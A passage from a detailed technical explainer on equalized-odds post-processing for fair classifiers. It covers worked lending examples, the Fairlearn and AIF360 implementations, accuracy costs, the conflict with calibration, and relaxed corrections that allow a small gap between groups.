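| Strict for group 0, loose for group 1 | 0.7375 | (0.33, 0.70) | 0.686 |

With the scores, the lender gets 0.725 whatever thresholds it used before, while with labels it gets 0.725 only if they came from the right thresholds. The bottom row is the worst because, as in case B, the lender has to mix at random in both groups. This can easily happen when a lender applies one numerical cutoff to everyone, since the same cutoff can be strict for one group and loose for another.

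Labels also make it harder to respond to a change in costs. Suppose a false negative costs 1 and a false positive now costs 1.5. With scores, the shared optimum moves to (0.2, 0.6), where the expected cost is 0.35 per person. A lender that has only the labels from the loose thresholds cannot reach that point. Its best option is still (0.4, 0.85), where the expected cost is now 0.375 per person.

### Two common implementations

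Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) implement different versions of the 2016 method. The newest releases are Fairlearn 0.14.0, from June 2026, and AIF360 0.6.1, from April 2024, according to the piwheels listings for *fairlearn* and *aif360*.

| | Fairlearn: ThresholdOptimizer | AIF360: EqOddsPostprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model output used | Scores, where the model provides them | Yes/no labels only |
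| Groups | Two or more | Two |
| Objective | Accuracy or balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy only |
| Random step | A probability for each person | A fixed share of each batch |
| Seed | Given when predicting | Given when creating the object |
| Tolerance for equalized odds | No | No |

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer takes a model compatible with the Python library scikit-learn, along with features, true outcomes and group membership. Its default constraint is demographic parity, so users have to request equalized odds. By default, it also retrains the model unless the user sets `prefit` to True.

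Fairlearn's default choice of model output changed in version 0.10, released in December 2023. It now uses predicted probabilities if the model provides them, another kind of score if it doesn't, and the model's final predictions only if neither is available. Earlier versions used the final prediction by default, which for a classifier is a yes or no. Anyone who ran one of them on a classifier with default settings was therefore correcting labels, with the losses described above. Older comparisons that name Fairlearn but not the version or the setting may have this problem.

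To find the shared point, Fairlearn tries 1,000 FPR values by default instead of using ternary search. For equalized odds it can maximize only accuracy or balanced accuracy, so a lender can't enter its own costs for the two kinds of mistake. It then builds each group's rule much as in the worked example. The chance of a positive prediction is

p_ignore·c + (1 − p_ignore)·(p₀·[score > t₀] + p₁·[score > t₁])

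Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and p₀ and p₁ add up to 1. With probability p_ignore, the rule ignores the score and gives a positive prediction with probability c. Since the search compares groups at the same FPR, c must equal that FPR so that this step changes only the TPR. In the worked example, group 0 has p_ignore = 0.125 and c = 0.4.

The user guide gives the fitted rules for the hospital readmission model, this time with equalized odds across six racial categories. The shared constant c is 0.511. The model's ROC curve is highest for Asian patients, so their rule is the most random, with a p_ignore of 0.445. An Asian patient with the highest possible risk score has about a 78% chance of a positive prediction, and one with the lowest has about a 23% chance. For patients in the category "Other", p_ignore is zero, and those chances are 100% and 0%.

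The predict function takes a seed as an argument. Without one, running it again on the same people can change some of their predictions.

Fairlearn 0.13.0, released in October 2025, added a tolerance setting for constraints on a single rate, such as equal TPRs, but using it with equalized odds produces an error. A draft proposal to add relaxed equalized odds was still open in November 2025. Cruz and Hardt's package, error_parity, already supports relaxed equalized odds. Its guide, *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer*, lists settings for the tolerance, separate costs for false positives and false negatives, and a seed.

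AIF360's EqOddsPostprocessing solves the linear program for yes/no outputs. The user supplies one dataset with the true labels and one with the predicted labels, and defines a "privileged" and an "unprivileged" group, so a lender with three groups has to merge two of them or leave one out. The documentation lists only three settings (the two group definitions and a seed), so the user can't change the objective or the size of the permitted gap.

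In theory, the random step draws lots separately for each person, but IBM's code works in batches. It shuffles the people in a batch who have the same group and label, then reverses the decisions for a fixed share of them, rounded down to a whole number. This keeps the number of reversals close to the target in a large batch, but the rounding can cancel the correction in a small one. In case A, the rule should reverse a quarter of group 0's decisions. If the lender processes applicants one at a time, a quarter of one rounds down to zero, so the code never reverses anything and the original gap of 0.2 remains. A lender that works this way would have to draw the lots itself, using the four fitted probabilities.

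Every call to predict also uses the seed to reset the random number generator that NumPy, Python's main numerical library, shares across the whole program. Other code that uses the generator then restarts the same sequence too. If two batches contain the same number of people with each label in each group, the code flips labels at the same positions in both, so an applicant's place in the file can decide the outcome.

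Results from old versions of AIF360 need more caution. Version 0.2.3, from March 2020, divided by each group's share of the dataset where it should have divided by the group's base rate. Suppose the privileged group makes up 80% of the data and both groups have a base rate of 0.5. The faulty equations then force the privileged group's TPR to be four times the other group's and its FPR to be a quarter of the other group's. They give the right constraint only by coincidence, for instance when the groups have equal sizes and equal base rates. The current code uses the base rate, and a changelog that Safety CLI reproduces lists the correction.

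AIF360 also includes Calibrated Equalized Odds, which is a different method despite the similar name. It replaces some people's scores with their group's base rate to narrow a chosen gap in error rates between groups while keeping the scores calibrated, so that they still match actual outcome rates. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a documentation project for bias-correction methods, classifies it as offering no fairness guarantee. In the paper's test on Adult, a standard income-prediction dataset, the method did not seem to make the model fairer.

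## How much accuracy it costs, and when a better fair predictor exists

The examples so far used invented counts. Hardt and colleagues measured the drop in performance on real data, using 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003 for people in four groups (Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black). Anyone who left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days on any account in the next 18 to 24 months counted as defaulting.

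The imagined lender breaks even on people with an 82% chance of repaying, so lending to a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as refusing a repayer. The 82% comes from a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. The most profitable policy sets a separate threshold for each group, at the score where 82% of that group repay. The table compares other policies with this one.

| Policy | Share of maximum profit | Profit given up |
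|---|---|---|
| Single threshold for everyone | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 7.2% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 30.2% |

Equalized odds costs the lender 2.75 times as much as equal opportunity because the scores predict default better for white people than for the other groups. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use that extra accuracy to turn away more of the white applicants who would default. Equalized odds prevents this by requiring false positive rates to match too, so the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. The lender also becomes more cautious, which makes loans slightly harder to get for creditworthy people in every group. Using a single threshold for all groups costs the lender almost nothing, but it makes creditworthy black applicants much less likely to qualify than white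 or Asian ones.

These percentages illustrate how the criteria differ and don't estimate what a real lender would lose. At a score of 620, about 18% of people default on at least one account, but only about 2% default on a given new loan. Hardt and colleagues used the broader measure because a higher default rate shows the contrast between equalized odds and equal opportunity more clearly.

The 19.8% may also combine two costs. The cost of the criterion is the profit the lender loses because equalized odds rules out the most profitable predictor, and every method that satisfies equalized odds has this cost. The cost of post-processing is any further loss from using only the score and the group, when a method with access to all the features might find a better predictor that is just as fair. The credit data contain no other features, so we cannot use them to separate the two costs.

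### Why correcting an ideal score costs nothing extra

The ideal score, R*, also called the Bayes optimal regressor, is the true probability of a positive outcome given everything the lender knows about an applicant, including the group, A. Hardt and colleagues prove that no equalized-odds predictor, however it uses the features, has a lower expected loss than the best one derived from R* and A. The same holds for equal opportunity and any other criterion that depends only on the group, the outcome and the decision.

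The proof turns any fair predictor into a derived one that performs equally well:

1. Take any predictor that satisfies equalized odds, using whatever features it likes.
2. For each new applicant, keep the ideal score and the group but set the other features aside. Draw replacement features at random from people with the same score and group.
3. Apply the original predictor to the replacement features.

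The new rule depends only on the score, the group and randomness, so it is a derived predictor. People in the same group with the same ideal score have the same probability of a positive outcome, whatever their other features. Swapping the features therefore leaves the TPR, the FPR and the expected loss unchanged.

For example, take 100 blue applicants with an ideal score of 0.7, of whom 60 own their homes and 40 rent. A fair predictor approves the owners and refuses the renters. Since 70% of owners and 70% of renters repay, it approves 42 of the 70 repayers and 18 of the 30 defaulters, which is 60% of each. Approving each of the 100 applicants with probability 0.6 gives the same rates.

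Now suppose 90% of the owners repay but only 40% of the renters do. Of the 100, 70 still repay, so a score of 0.7 for all of them is right on average but no longer ideal. The original predictor now approves 54 of the 70 repayers (77%) and 6 of the 30 defaulters (20%), while the lottery still approves 60% of both. The score doesn't distinguish owners from renters, and post-processing cannot recover that information.

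### Scores that are nearly ideal

No real score is exactly ideal, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the loss from starting with an imperfect score R̂. The bound uses the conditional Kolmogorov distance between R̂ and R*:

d = the largest value of |P(R̂ > t | A = a, Y = y) − P(R* > t | A = a, Y = y)| over all groups a, outcomes y and thresholds t

With two groups, there are four sets of people: blue repayers, blue defaulters, orange repayers and orange defaulters. For each set and each threshold, the share of people above the threshold can differ between the real score and the ideal one. The distance d is the largest of these differences. The shares are the groups' true and false positive rates, so d is the most that any of these rates can change when the real score replaces the ideal one at the same threshold.

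For losses between 0 and 1, the best equalized-odds predictor derived from R̂ has an expected loss at most 2√2·d above that of the best equalized-odds predictor of any kind. The excess error is at most 2.8 percentage points when d is 0.01, and at most 14 when d is 0.05. When d is above about 0.18, the bound exceeds 50 points and is useless, because the better of the two constant predictors is never wrong more than half the time.

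A lender can't calculate d because it doesn't know the ideal score. The theorem gives the lender reason to expect good results from a good score, but the lender can't use it to verify a particular correction. A predictor close to the best fair predictor may still be inaccurate, because the features may be poor. Hardt and colleagues advise investing in better features and more data first, and post-processing only when that is no longer possible.

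### A fair predictor that the correction cannot reach

The earlier example from Woodworth and colleagues, in which the group predicts the outcome slightly better than the only other feature, shows how badly the correction can do when it starts from the wrong output. In general form, the group differs from the outcome with probability ε and the feature with probability 2ε, and the two are independent once the outcome is known. With ε = 0.05, as before, and 2,000 people, half of them truly positive, the expected counts are:

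| Group | Feature | Positive | Negative | Chance of a positive outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 855 | 5 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0 | 95 | 45 | 0.679 |
| 0 | 1 | 45 | 95 | 0.321 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 855 | 0.006 |

The chance of a positive outcome is above 0.5 for everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0, so the most accurate classifier ignores the feature and predicts from group membership alone. Its error rate is 5%, which equalized-odds post-processing raises to 50%. Predicting from the feature alone gives both groups a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.9, with an error rate of 10%.

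No equalized-odds predictor has an error rate below 10% here. Requiring equalized odds therefore adds 5 percentage points to the error rate, and post-processing the classifier's decisions adds another 40.

The optimality theorem doesn't apply because it starts from the ideal score, shown in the last column of the table. The classifier outputs only whether that score is above 0.5, which discards the useful feature.

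A model that outputs the score solves this problem. Squared loss penalizes the squared difference between score and outcome, so with enough data, a model of unrestricted form trained on it learns the values in the last column. The lender can then use a threshold of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0. Everyone whose feature is 1 gets a yes and everyone else gets a no, with an error rate of 10% and no lottery. Woodworth and colleagues note that other strictly convex losses also work. Hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is convex but not strictly convex, and the best model under it again ignores the feature.

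Real models are restricted in form, however, and the restrictions can bring the failure back even with squared loss. Suppose a linear model may use only one input. Training selects the group, which predicts slightly better than the feature, and the model gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.95 and everyone in group 0 a score of 0.05. Scores don't vary within a group, so the correction again has an error rate of 50%. A one-input model that used the feature would satisfy equalized odds with a squared loss of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the constant score of 0.5 that the correction leaves. Woodworth and colleagues prove a similar result for a cap on the total size of a linear model's coefficients when ε is between 0.08 and 0.25. Such restrictions are common because a model without them tends to fit noise in limited data.

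The usual measures of fit may not reveal the problem. The one-input model's squared loss is 0.0475, not far above the ideal score's 0.0355, but its conditional Kolmogorov distance from the ideal score is 0.9.

Correcting a classifier that is already nearly fair adds little error. Woodworth and colleagues prove that correcting a yes/no classifier with an equalized-odds gap of α adds at most α to its error rate, provided that it does no worse than chance in either group. Both groups can always move to the higher of the two FPRs and the lower of the two TPRs. This worsens each rate by at most α, and the change in the overall error rate is a weighted average of these changes. Case A nearly reaches the bound: the gap is 0.2, and the correction adds 0.198 to the error rate when group 0 makes up 99% of the population. In the counterexample the gap is 1, so the bound does not limit the added error.

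Such failures may be rare in practice, since Cruz and Hardt did not find them in the tabular datasets they tested.

### When training with the constraint does better

The alternative to post-processing is to train the model with equalized odds as a constraint. Tang and Zhang prove that, with the same objective, the best predictor trained this way is at least as accurate as the best correction of a yes/no classifier.

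A correction of yes/no outputs must give the truly positive and the truly negative the same chance of a yes if they belong to the same group and received the same original decision. A model trained on all the features can treat them differently. Tang and Zhang show that this restriction is the only difference between the two approaches, since constrained training that had to obey it could reach exactly the same shared operating points as post-processing. In Woodworth and colleagues' example, the original classifier gives everyone in group 1 a yes, so the correction has to approve that group's positives and negatives at the same rate. The rule based on the feature approves 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives.

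This result is compatible with the 2016 theorem because the theorem is about the ideal score, not yes/no decisions. Constrained training has an advantage only when the features contain useful information that is missing from the model's output.

Tang and Zhang also show that a classifier without randomness satisfies equalized odds only if people whose features lead to a yes make up the same share of the positives in every group, and the same share of the negatives in every group. The rule based on the feature above meets this condition, but a classifier trained for accuracy generally won't. Their guarantee for randomized post-processing holds only if the original classifier is useful within each group, and Woodworth and colleagues' classifier is not.

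A better fair predictor may exist but be very hard to find. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, even for linear models, finding a nearly fair predictor that comes close to the best fair one can take exponential time in the worst case, assuming that a certain logic problem is computationally hard. They propose combining the two approaches by training under a constraint that allows a small gap, and then correcting the remaining gap using separate data. Because that gap is already small, the correction sacrifices little accuracy. But solving the training step exactly is intractable for most kinds of model, so in practice it has to be approximated.

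Equalized correlations is a weaker criterion than equalized odds that limits only the correlations between score, group and outcome. For linear models trained with squared loss, correcting the best model after training to meet this criterion gives as low a loss as building the criterion into training.

### The second price: calibration

Equalized odds also changes what can be inferred about an applicant from a decision. In the original lending example, the correction moved blue applicants to the orange group's operating point of (0.3, 0.6).

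| | Blue before | Blue after | Orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants who would repay | 86% | 75% | 57% |
| Refused applicants who would repay | 27% | 46% | 28% |

Before the correction, refused applicants in the two groups were almost equally likely to have repaid. Afterwards, nearly half the refused blue applicants would have repaid, compared with 28% of the refused orange ones. Repayment rates among approved applicants still differ too, because when error rates are equal, the group with the higher base rate has a larger share of repayers among those approved.

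For scores, the corresponding property is calibration within groups. In each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7, for example, should turn out positive. Otherwise a decision maker has a reason to read the same score differently depending on the group. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a calibrated score can have the same average among the truly positive people in both groups, and the same average among the truly negative, only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Similarly, a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

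A dispute over COMPAS prompted this work. COMPAS is a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants received higher risk scores than white defendants. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were calibrated for both races, and both findings can be true of the same scores.

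*On Fairness and Calibration* contains a short geometric proof of the conflict. Let F be the average score of a group's negatives, and let M be the average of 1 minus the score among its positives. These generalize the false positive and false negative rates to scores. A calibrated score averages out to the group's base rate μ, so

μ·(1 − M) + (1 − μ)·F = μ, which gives M = F·(1 − μ)/μ

In the blue group, with a base rate of 0.6, M is two thirds of F. In the orange group, with a base rate of 0.4, M is one and a half times F. The groups can have the same F and M only if F and M are both zero, which means perfect prediction.

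A lender that insists on calibrated scores can still equalize one error rate, or one weighted sum of the two, across groups. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no method does this with lower error than withholding information at random, which is how AIF360's Calibrated Equalized Odds works. Suppose the better-served group has a base rate of 0.4 and an F (the average score among people with a negative outcome) of 0.2, while the other group's F is 0.3. Giving a random half of the better-served group a score of 0.4 raises its F to 0.3 and keeps its scores calibrated. If the other group's F were 0.45, the two could not be equalized, because giving everyone in the better-served group a score of 0.4 would raise its F only to 0.4.

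"On Fairness and Calibration" (Pleiss et al., 2017) uses three datasets to test a post-processing method that equalizes one error measure between groups while keeping the scores calibrated. On Adult, equalizing false negatives between men and women widened the difference in false positives. On a heart-disease dataset, the weighted errors of middle-aged and older people were already similar, so little had to change. On COMPAS, the method could not equalize false positives between Black and white defendants. Equalized-odds post-processing brought the error rates together on all three datasets, but the scores lost their calibration.

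Calibration and equal error rates conflict less if one applies to the scores and the other to the decisions. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require the scores to be calibrated but only the decisions, made by applying one cutoff to everyone, to have equal error rates. Calibrated scores can produce a given set of decisions if, in every group, the share of approved people who are truly positive is at least the cutoff and the share of refused people who are truly positive is below it.

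The corrected lending decisions pass this test at a cutoff of 0.5. The lender can give blue applicants a calibrated score of 0.75 if approved and 0.46 if refused, and orange applicants 0.57 if approved and 0.28 if refused. Approving everyone who scores above 0.5 then reproduces the decisions. If a false positive cost 1.5 times as much as a false negative, the right cutoff would be 0.6. The linear program would still choose the same operating point, but no calibrated score could produce those decisions at that cutoff, because only 57% of approved orange applicants repay.

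More informative features make the test easier to pass. Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS and eliminated the difference in the decisions' error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues could not do this because they required the scores themselves to have both properties. But an approval or a refusal still means something different in each group, as with the 75% and 57% above.

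### Changing the stakes of the decision

That remaining difference comes from unequal base rates. Penn and Patty (2026) point out in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* that base rates are not always fixed. People may change their behaviour if they know how a classifier will treat them, and an institution can influence this by changing the stakes, meaning how much better off a person is with a favourable decision than an unfavourable one.

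In their model, a person decides whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying taxes correctly. Complying has a personal cost c, and it raises the chance of a favourable decision from the FPR to the TPR. With stakes of s, the person complies if

c ≤ s·(TPR − FPR)

The institution first uses randomized post-processing to equalize the error rates, then sets the stakes for each group so that the same share of each complies. Because error rates and base rates are then equal, a favourable decision implies the same probability of compliance in both groups.

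Suppose compliance costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Without incentives, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second comply. With a shared operating point of (0.3, 0.6), stakes of about 3.3 for the second group raise its compliance to 50%, while the first group's stakes stay at zero. The same decision then has different consequences for the two groups, which Penn and Patty prove is unavoidable when one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution. If the two cost distributions cross at a positive cost, equal stakes can equalize compliance. If they cross only at negative costs, equal stakes can do so only by penalizing compliance.

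The formula also implies that the correction weakens blue applicants' incentive to comply. Moving blue from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.6) halves the difference between its TPR and FPR, so the stakes for blue applicants would have to double to keep the incentive the same.

Penn and Patty present their scheme as a proof of what is possible and don't recommend it for any particular use. It can suit settings such as tax compliance or benefits eligibility, where people can respond to the rule before the institution classifies them, but not decisions based on a medical diagnosis or past criminal history, which no incentive can change.

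## From one solution to a range: allowing a small gap

Every version of the correction described so far makes the groups' error rates exactly equal. A lender might accept a small gap in exchange for better accuracy, but the 2016 method doesn't let it specify one.

### Why the strict method gives one trade-off point

With two groups, the correction sets four rates: a TPR and an FPR for each group. Equalized odds requires the two TPRs to be equal and the two FPRs to be equal, which leaves one shared operating point (F, T). In Cruz and Hardt's formulation, the program finds the F and T with the lowest expected cost. The gap does not appear in this problem because every group has FPR F and TPR T. For given data and costs, the lowest expected cost is normally reached at one operating point, so there is one pair of accuracy and gap.

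Changing the weights on false positives and false negatives moves the shared point but leaves the gap at zero. In case A with a base rate of 0.5, the change can move the optimum from (0.3, 0.7) to refusing or approving everyone, which lowers accuracy from 0.70 to 0.50.

A lender can partly close the gap by applying the strict correction to a random share of applicants. If the corrected rule handles half of them and the original model the other half, each group's expected operating point is halfway between its old and new ones, so the gap halves. In case A, this gives a gap of 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.75. This method works with software that offers only the strict correction, as Fairlearn does for equalized odds. But it adds another random step to the decision, and a more accurate rule with the same gap often exists.

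### One operating point for each group

Cruz and Hardt find the most accurate rule for a given gap with a larger linear program. Each group a has its own operating point (F_a, T_a), which can lie anywhere in that group's ROC hull. The program minimizes the same cost as before, subject to

|F_a − F_b| ≤ r and |T_a − T_b| ≤ r for every pair of groups a and b

F = the sum over groups of (group's share of all truly negative people) × F_a

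T = the sum over groups of (group's share of all truly positive people) × T_a

When r is zero, the groups' points coincide and this becomes the strict problem. When r is at least as large as the gap between the groups' unconstrained optima, the limits have no effect. For values of r between these two, the overall point (F, T) is an average of the groups' points and may lie outside the region the hulls share.

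The table shows the solutions for case A with groups of equal size. Again, k is the chance of keeping a yes in group 0, and u is the chance of changing a no to a yes.

| Slack r | Group 0's operating point | k | u | Group 0 accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.8125 | 0.1875 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| 0.1 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
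| 0.2 | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Group 1 stays at (0.3, 0.7) throughout, because no point in its quadrilateral has a larger difference between TPR and FPR. Group 0 may have a TPR up to r higher than group 1's and an FPR up to r lower, so its accuracy can reach 0.70 + r and overall accuracy can reach 0.70 + r/2. The slack reduces the levelling down, but only group 0 gains accuracy.

Group sizes now matter, unlike in the strict version of case A. If group 0 makes up 80% of the population, overall accuracy is 0.70 + 0.8r, so the same slack raises accuracy more.

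In case A, accuracy rises linearly with the allowed gap r, and applying the strict correction to a random share of people does just as well. In case B, with equal-sized groups, accuracy is 0.70 + 0.2r until it reaches 0.725 at r = 0.125, where the random-share method would give about 0.722. At that point group 0 has its original decisions back, and group 1 keeps three quarters of its positives instead of two thirds. Accuracy then rises more slowly, by 1/6 of any further increase in r, until it reaches the original 0.7625 at r = 0.35.

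The curve always has this general shape, with the first increase in the allowed gap raising it at least as much as any later increase of the same size. Choosing at random between the solutions for two values of r gives a gap no larger than the average of the two, so the curve can't fall below the straight line between them.

Slack does not prevent the collapse to a constant predictor, though. In case A with a base rate of 0.2, the strict program refused everyone. With r = 0.1 and equal groups, the relaxed program still refuses everyone in group 1 and approves only one in nine of the people in group 0 whom the original predictor approved. Accuracy rises from 0.80 to about 0.806, with TPRs of 0.1 and 0. With r = 0.2, the original decisions are allowed again, but their accuracy is 0.80, and the program can reach 0.811 by keeping two ninths of group 0's original approvals and refusing everyone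 in group 1. A lender that wants to find the truly positive people has to give missed positives more weight in the loss, since the slack only limits the difference between groups.

Cruz and Hardt's package, error_parity, solves this program for any model that produces scores. It has been available under the open-source MIT licence since January 2024, according to *Error-Parity* (Cruz, 2024). Its default tolerance is zero, which gives the strict correction. Users can also choose how to measure the distance between two groups' operating points, according to the package's *Constraints* page. The default is the larger of the TPR and FPR differences, as in the equalized-odds gap. With straight-line distance, groups that differ by 0.05 on both rates are about 0.07 apart and would fail a tolerance of 0.05.

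### When slack removes the lottery

Under strict equality, the shared point usually lies inside the hull of at least one group, and that group can reach it only by randomizing decisions, which discards some of the information in its scores. Allowing some slack lets the group's point move outward. Once the point reaches the ROC curve itself, a single threshold is enough. In an example that Cruz and Hardt plot, a slack of 0.05 puts every group on the edge of its hull, and they report that the solution no longer needs randomization.

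The earlier example with high, middle and low scores shows the change step by step. Group 1 keeps its loose threshold, at (0.4, 0.85), in every row.

| Slack r | Group 0's operating point | Chance of approval, high or middle score | Chance of approval, low score | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.4, 0.85) | 92.5% | 17.5% | 0.725 |
| 0.05 | (0.35, 0.90) | 99.2% | 7.5% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | (0.3, 0.9) | 100% | 0% | 0.7625 |

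Allowing a gap of 0.05 recovers two thirds of the lost accuracy and cuts the share of high and middle scorers refused by lottery from 7.5% to 0.8%. If the allowed gap is 0.1, the original thresholds are already within the limit.

A point on a straight edge of the hull, between two points of the curve, requires a random choice between two thresholds. With many distinct scores, these edges are short and the random choice affects few people. If the model outputs only yes/no labels, the hull's only corners are the model's own operating point and the two constant rules, and every other point requires a random choice. Group 0 in case A therefore needs one at every slack below 0.2.

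### Transforming the scores instead

The Fair Score Transformer, a method from Wei, Natesan Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, produces a range of trade-offs by another route. It changes the scores first and applies a threshold afterwards. Its setting ε limits differences in average scores. For each group a and outcome y, the new score R′ must satisfy

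−ε ≤ E[R′ | A = a, Y = y] − E[R′ | Y = y] ≤ ε

where E denotes an average. The average score of blue repayers, for example, must be within ε of the average for all repayers. Two groups can lie on opposite sides of the overall average, so their averages can differ by as much as 2ε.

Among all the scores that meet these limits, the method picks the ones closest to the original scores R, as measured by cross-entropy, the average of −R·log R′ − (1 − R)·log(1 − R′). Wei and colleagues show that the solution has a closed form:

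R′ = (1 + μ − √((1 + μ)² − 4μR)) / (2μ), or R′ = R when μ = 0

A positive μ lowers a score and a negative one raises it. With μ = 0.5, a score of 0.6 becomes about 0.475, and with μ = −0.5 it becomes about 0.704. When each person's group is available, μ is calculated from only the group and the original score, using two fitted numbers per group. The method can also run without the group at decision time by estimating it from the other features, which the 2016 method can't do. The last step applies one threshold to everyone's new score, with no random draw.

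With this threshold, a small ε no longer guarantees a small equalized-odds gap, because groups with the same average score can have different shares of people above the threshold. Suppose every blue repayer has a new score of 0.6, while half the orange repayers have 0.8 and the other half 0.4. Both averages are 0.6, so these scores satisfy the condition for repayers even with ε at zero. A threshold of 0.5 approves all the blue repayers but only half the orange ones, a TPR difference of 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 approves no blue repayers and half the orange ones, and a threshold of 0.3 approves everyone.

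Wei and colleagues warn that thresholding scores into decisions can weaken the fairness guarantee. In their tests, particularly on the Adult dataset, the method sometimes did not reach gaps in decisions as small as those other methods reached. The guarantee on scores also depends on the original model being well calibrated.

Baldini and colleagues, who used the method on text classifiers, also found that ε did not always track the gap in decisions, so they searched over pairs of ε and threshold. They fitted the transformation for each ε on one part of their development data, measured accuracy and the gap for each threshold on another part, and kept the pairs that no other pair beat on both measures. The user can then choose a trade-off between accuracy and the gap, but has to measure the gap for each pair because no setting guarantees a particular gap.

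### Several criteria at once

A lender may face more than one fairness requirement. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, extend the search for operating points to several criteria, each with its own tolerance. Their method can limit differences in TPR, FPR and approval rate (demographic parity), as well as in precision (the share of approved people who are truly positive) and the false omission rate (the share of refused people who are truly positive).

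Precision is a ratio of rates, so a limit on its difference between groups doesn't fit directly into a linear program. Jiang and Dobriban use the fact that numbers lie within δ of one another exactly when some central value lies within δ/2 of all of them. Once they fix the central value, each group's limit becomes a straight line through (0, 0). For instance, a precision of at least 0.6 requires T ≥ 1.5F in a group with a base rate of 0.5, and T ≥ 2.25F in one with a base rate of 0.4. The method tries up to 1,000 central values, solves a linear program for each and keeps the best result.

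If no operating points satisfy all the limits, the method multiplies every tolerance by the same factor, using the smallest one that makes a solution possible. A user therefore has to check which tolerances the method used.

The last step is to build a rule that reaches the chosen points. Many rules can reach the same point, as the two lotteries did in the scores example. Jiang and Dobriban start from a threshold rule on the edge of each group's hull and look for the rule expected to flip the fewest of the threshold rule's decisions.

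They tested the method on COMPAS, with 5,278 defendants in two racial groups, and on ACSIncome, a US Census survey dataset of about 1.66 million people, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They limited the differences in approval share, TPR, FPR and precision to 0.05 each. The table gives averages on test data over 50 runs, before and after the correction.

| | COMPAS, two racial groups | ACSIncome, men and women | ACSIncome, five racial groups |
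|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 → 0.61 | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.79 → 0.69 |
| Approval-share difference | 0.28 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.25 → 0.05 |
| TPR difference | 0.27 → 0.03 | 0.14 → 0.05 | 0.24 → 0.05 |
| FPR difference | 0.19 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.02 | 0.09 → 0.03 |
| Precision difference | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.23 → 0.07 |
| False omission rate difference (not limited) | 0.03 → 0.15 | 0.06 → 0.14 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
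| Flipped decisions | 6% | 2% | 3% |

The method came close to the best accuracy available. When Jiang and Dobriban chose the operating points using the test data, which no real user could do, accuracy was 0.62 on COMPAS, and on ACSIncome it was the same as in the table. Two of the precision differences exceed 0.05, but they count a limit as met if the average is within two standard deviations of it.

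Most of the lost accuracy comes from combining the criteria. For comparison, Jiang and Dobriban ran a relaxed correction by Xian and Zhao with a limit of 0.05 on equalized odds alone. Its accuracy was 0.67 on COMPAS and 0.78 on both versions of ACSIncome, but it left precision differences of 0.14 on COMPAS and 0.33 on the ACSIncome version with five racial groups.

The criterion that Jiang and Dobriban left out got worse in all three tests. They then limited the differences in TPR, precision and false omission rate to 0.10 and dropped the other limits. Across the five racial groups in ACSIncome, accuracy fell from 0.78 to about 0.57 and the FPR difference rose from 0.09 to nearly 0.6. The method still had to loosen the tolerances in 66% of runs, though only by about 4% on average.

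Jiang and Dobriban count flipped decisions relative to the threshold rule on the hull, although they describe the method as making few changes to the original classifier's predictions. If the method moves a group's threshold and the new point lies on the hull, the count is zero, however many people get a different decision. The share of flipped decisions therefore reflects how much randomness the rule adds more than how many people it affects.

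### Choosing r and reporting the result

No formula gives the right slack, because it depends on how much harm a remaining difference does. A slack of r = 0.05, for example, lets the lender refuse up to 50 more of every 1,000 orange applicants who would repay than it would at the blue group's rate. If an outside requirement sets the limit, the lender can start there. Otherwise it can calculate the whole curve, as Cruz and Hardt do by raising r in steps of 0.01 from zero to the unconstrained model's gap. After a bend in the curve, like the one at 0.125 in case B, more slack gains less accuracy.

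The slack limits the gap only on the data used to fit the correction. In Jiang and Dobriban's comparison, Xian and Zhao's correction had a limit of 0.05, but its average TPR difference on the COMPAS test data was 0.09. Cruz and Hardt fit the correction for each value of r on validation data, then measure accuracy and the gap on separate test data, with confidence intervals from bootstrap resampling. A report on a relaxed correction should likewise give the measured gap and its interval alongside r.

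It should also give each group's TPR and FPR. A gap of 0.1 can mean TPRs of 0.8 and 0.7, as in case A with a base rate of 0.5, or 0.1 and 0, as with a base rate of 0.2. The rates also show which group the remaining difference favours. In case A with a base rate of 0.5, it favours group 0, which has both the higher TPR and the lower FPR. Readers also need the costs, the distance measure, the share of people whose decision depends on a random draw, and the accuracy both at r = 0 and without any limit.

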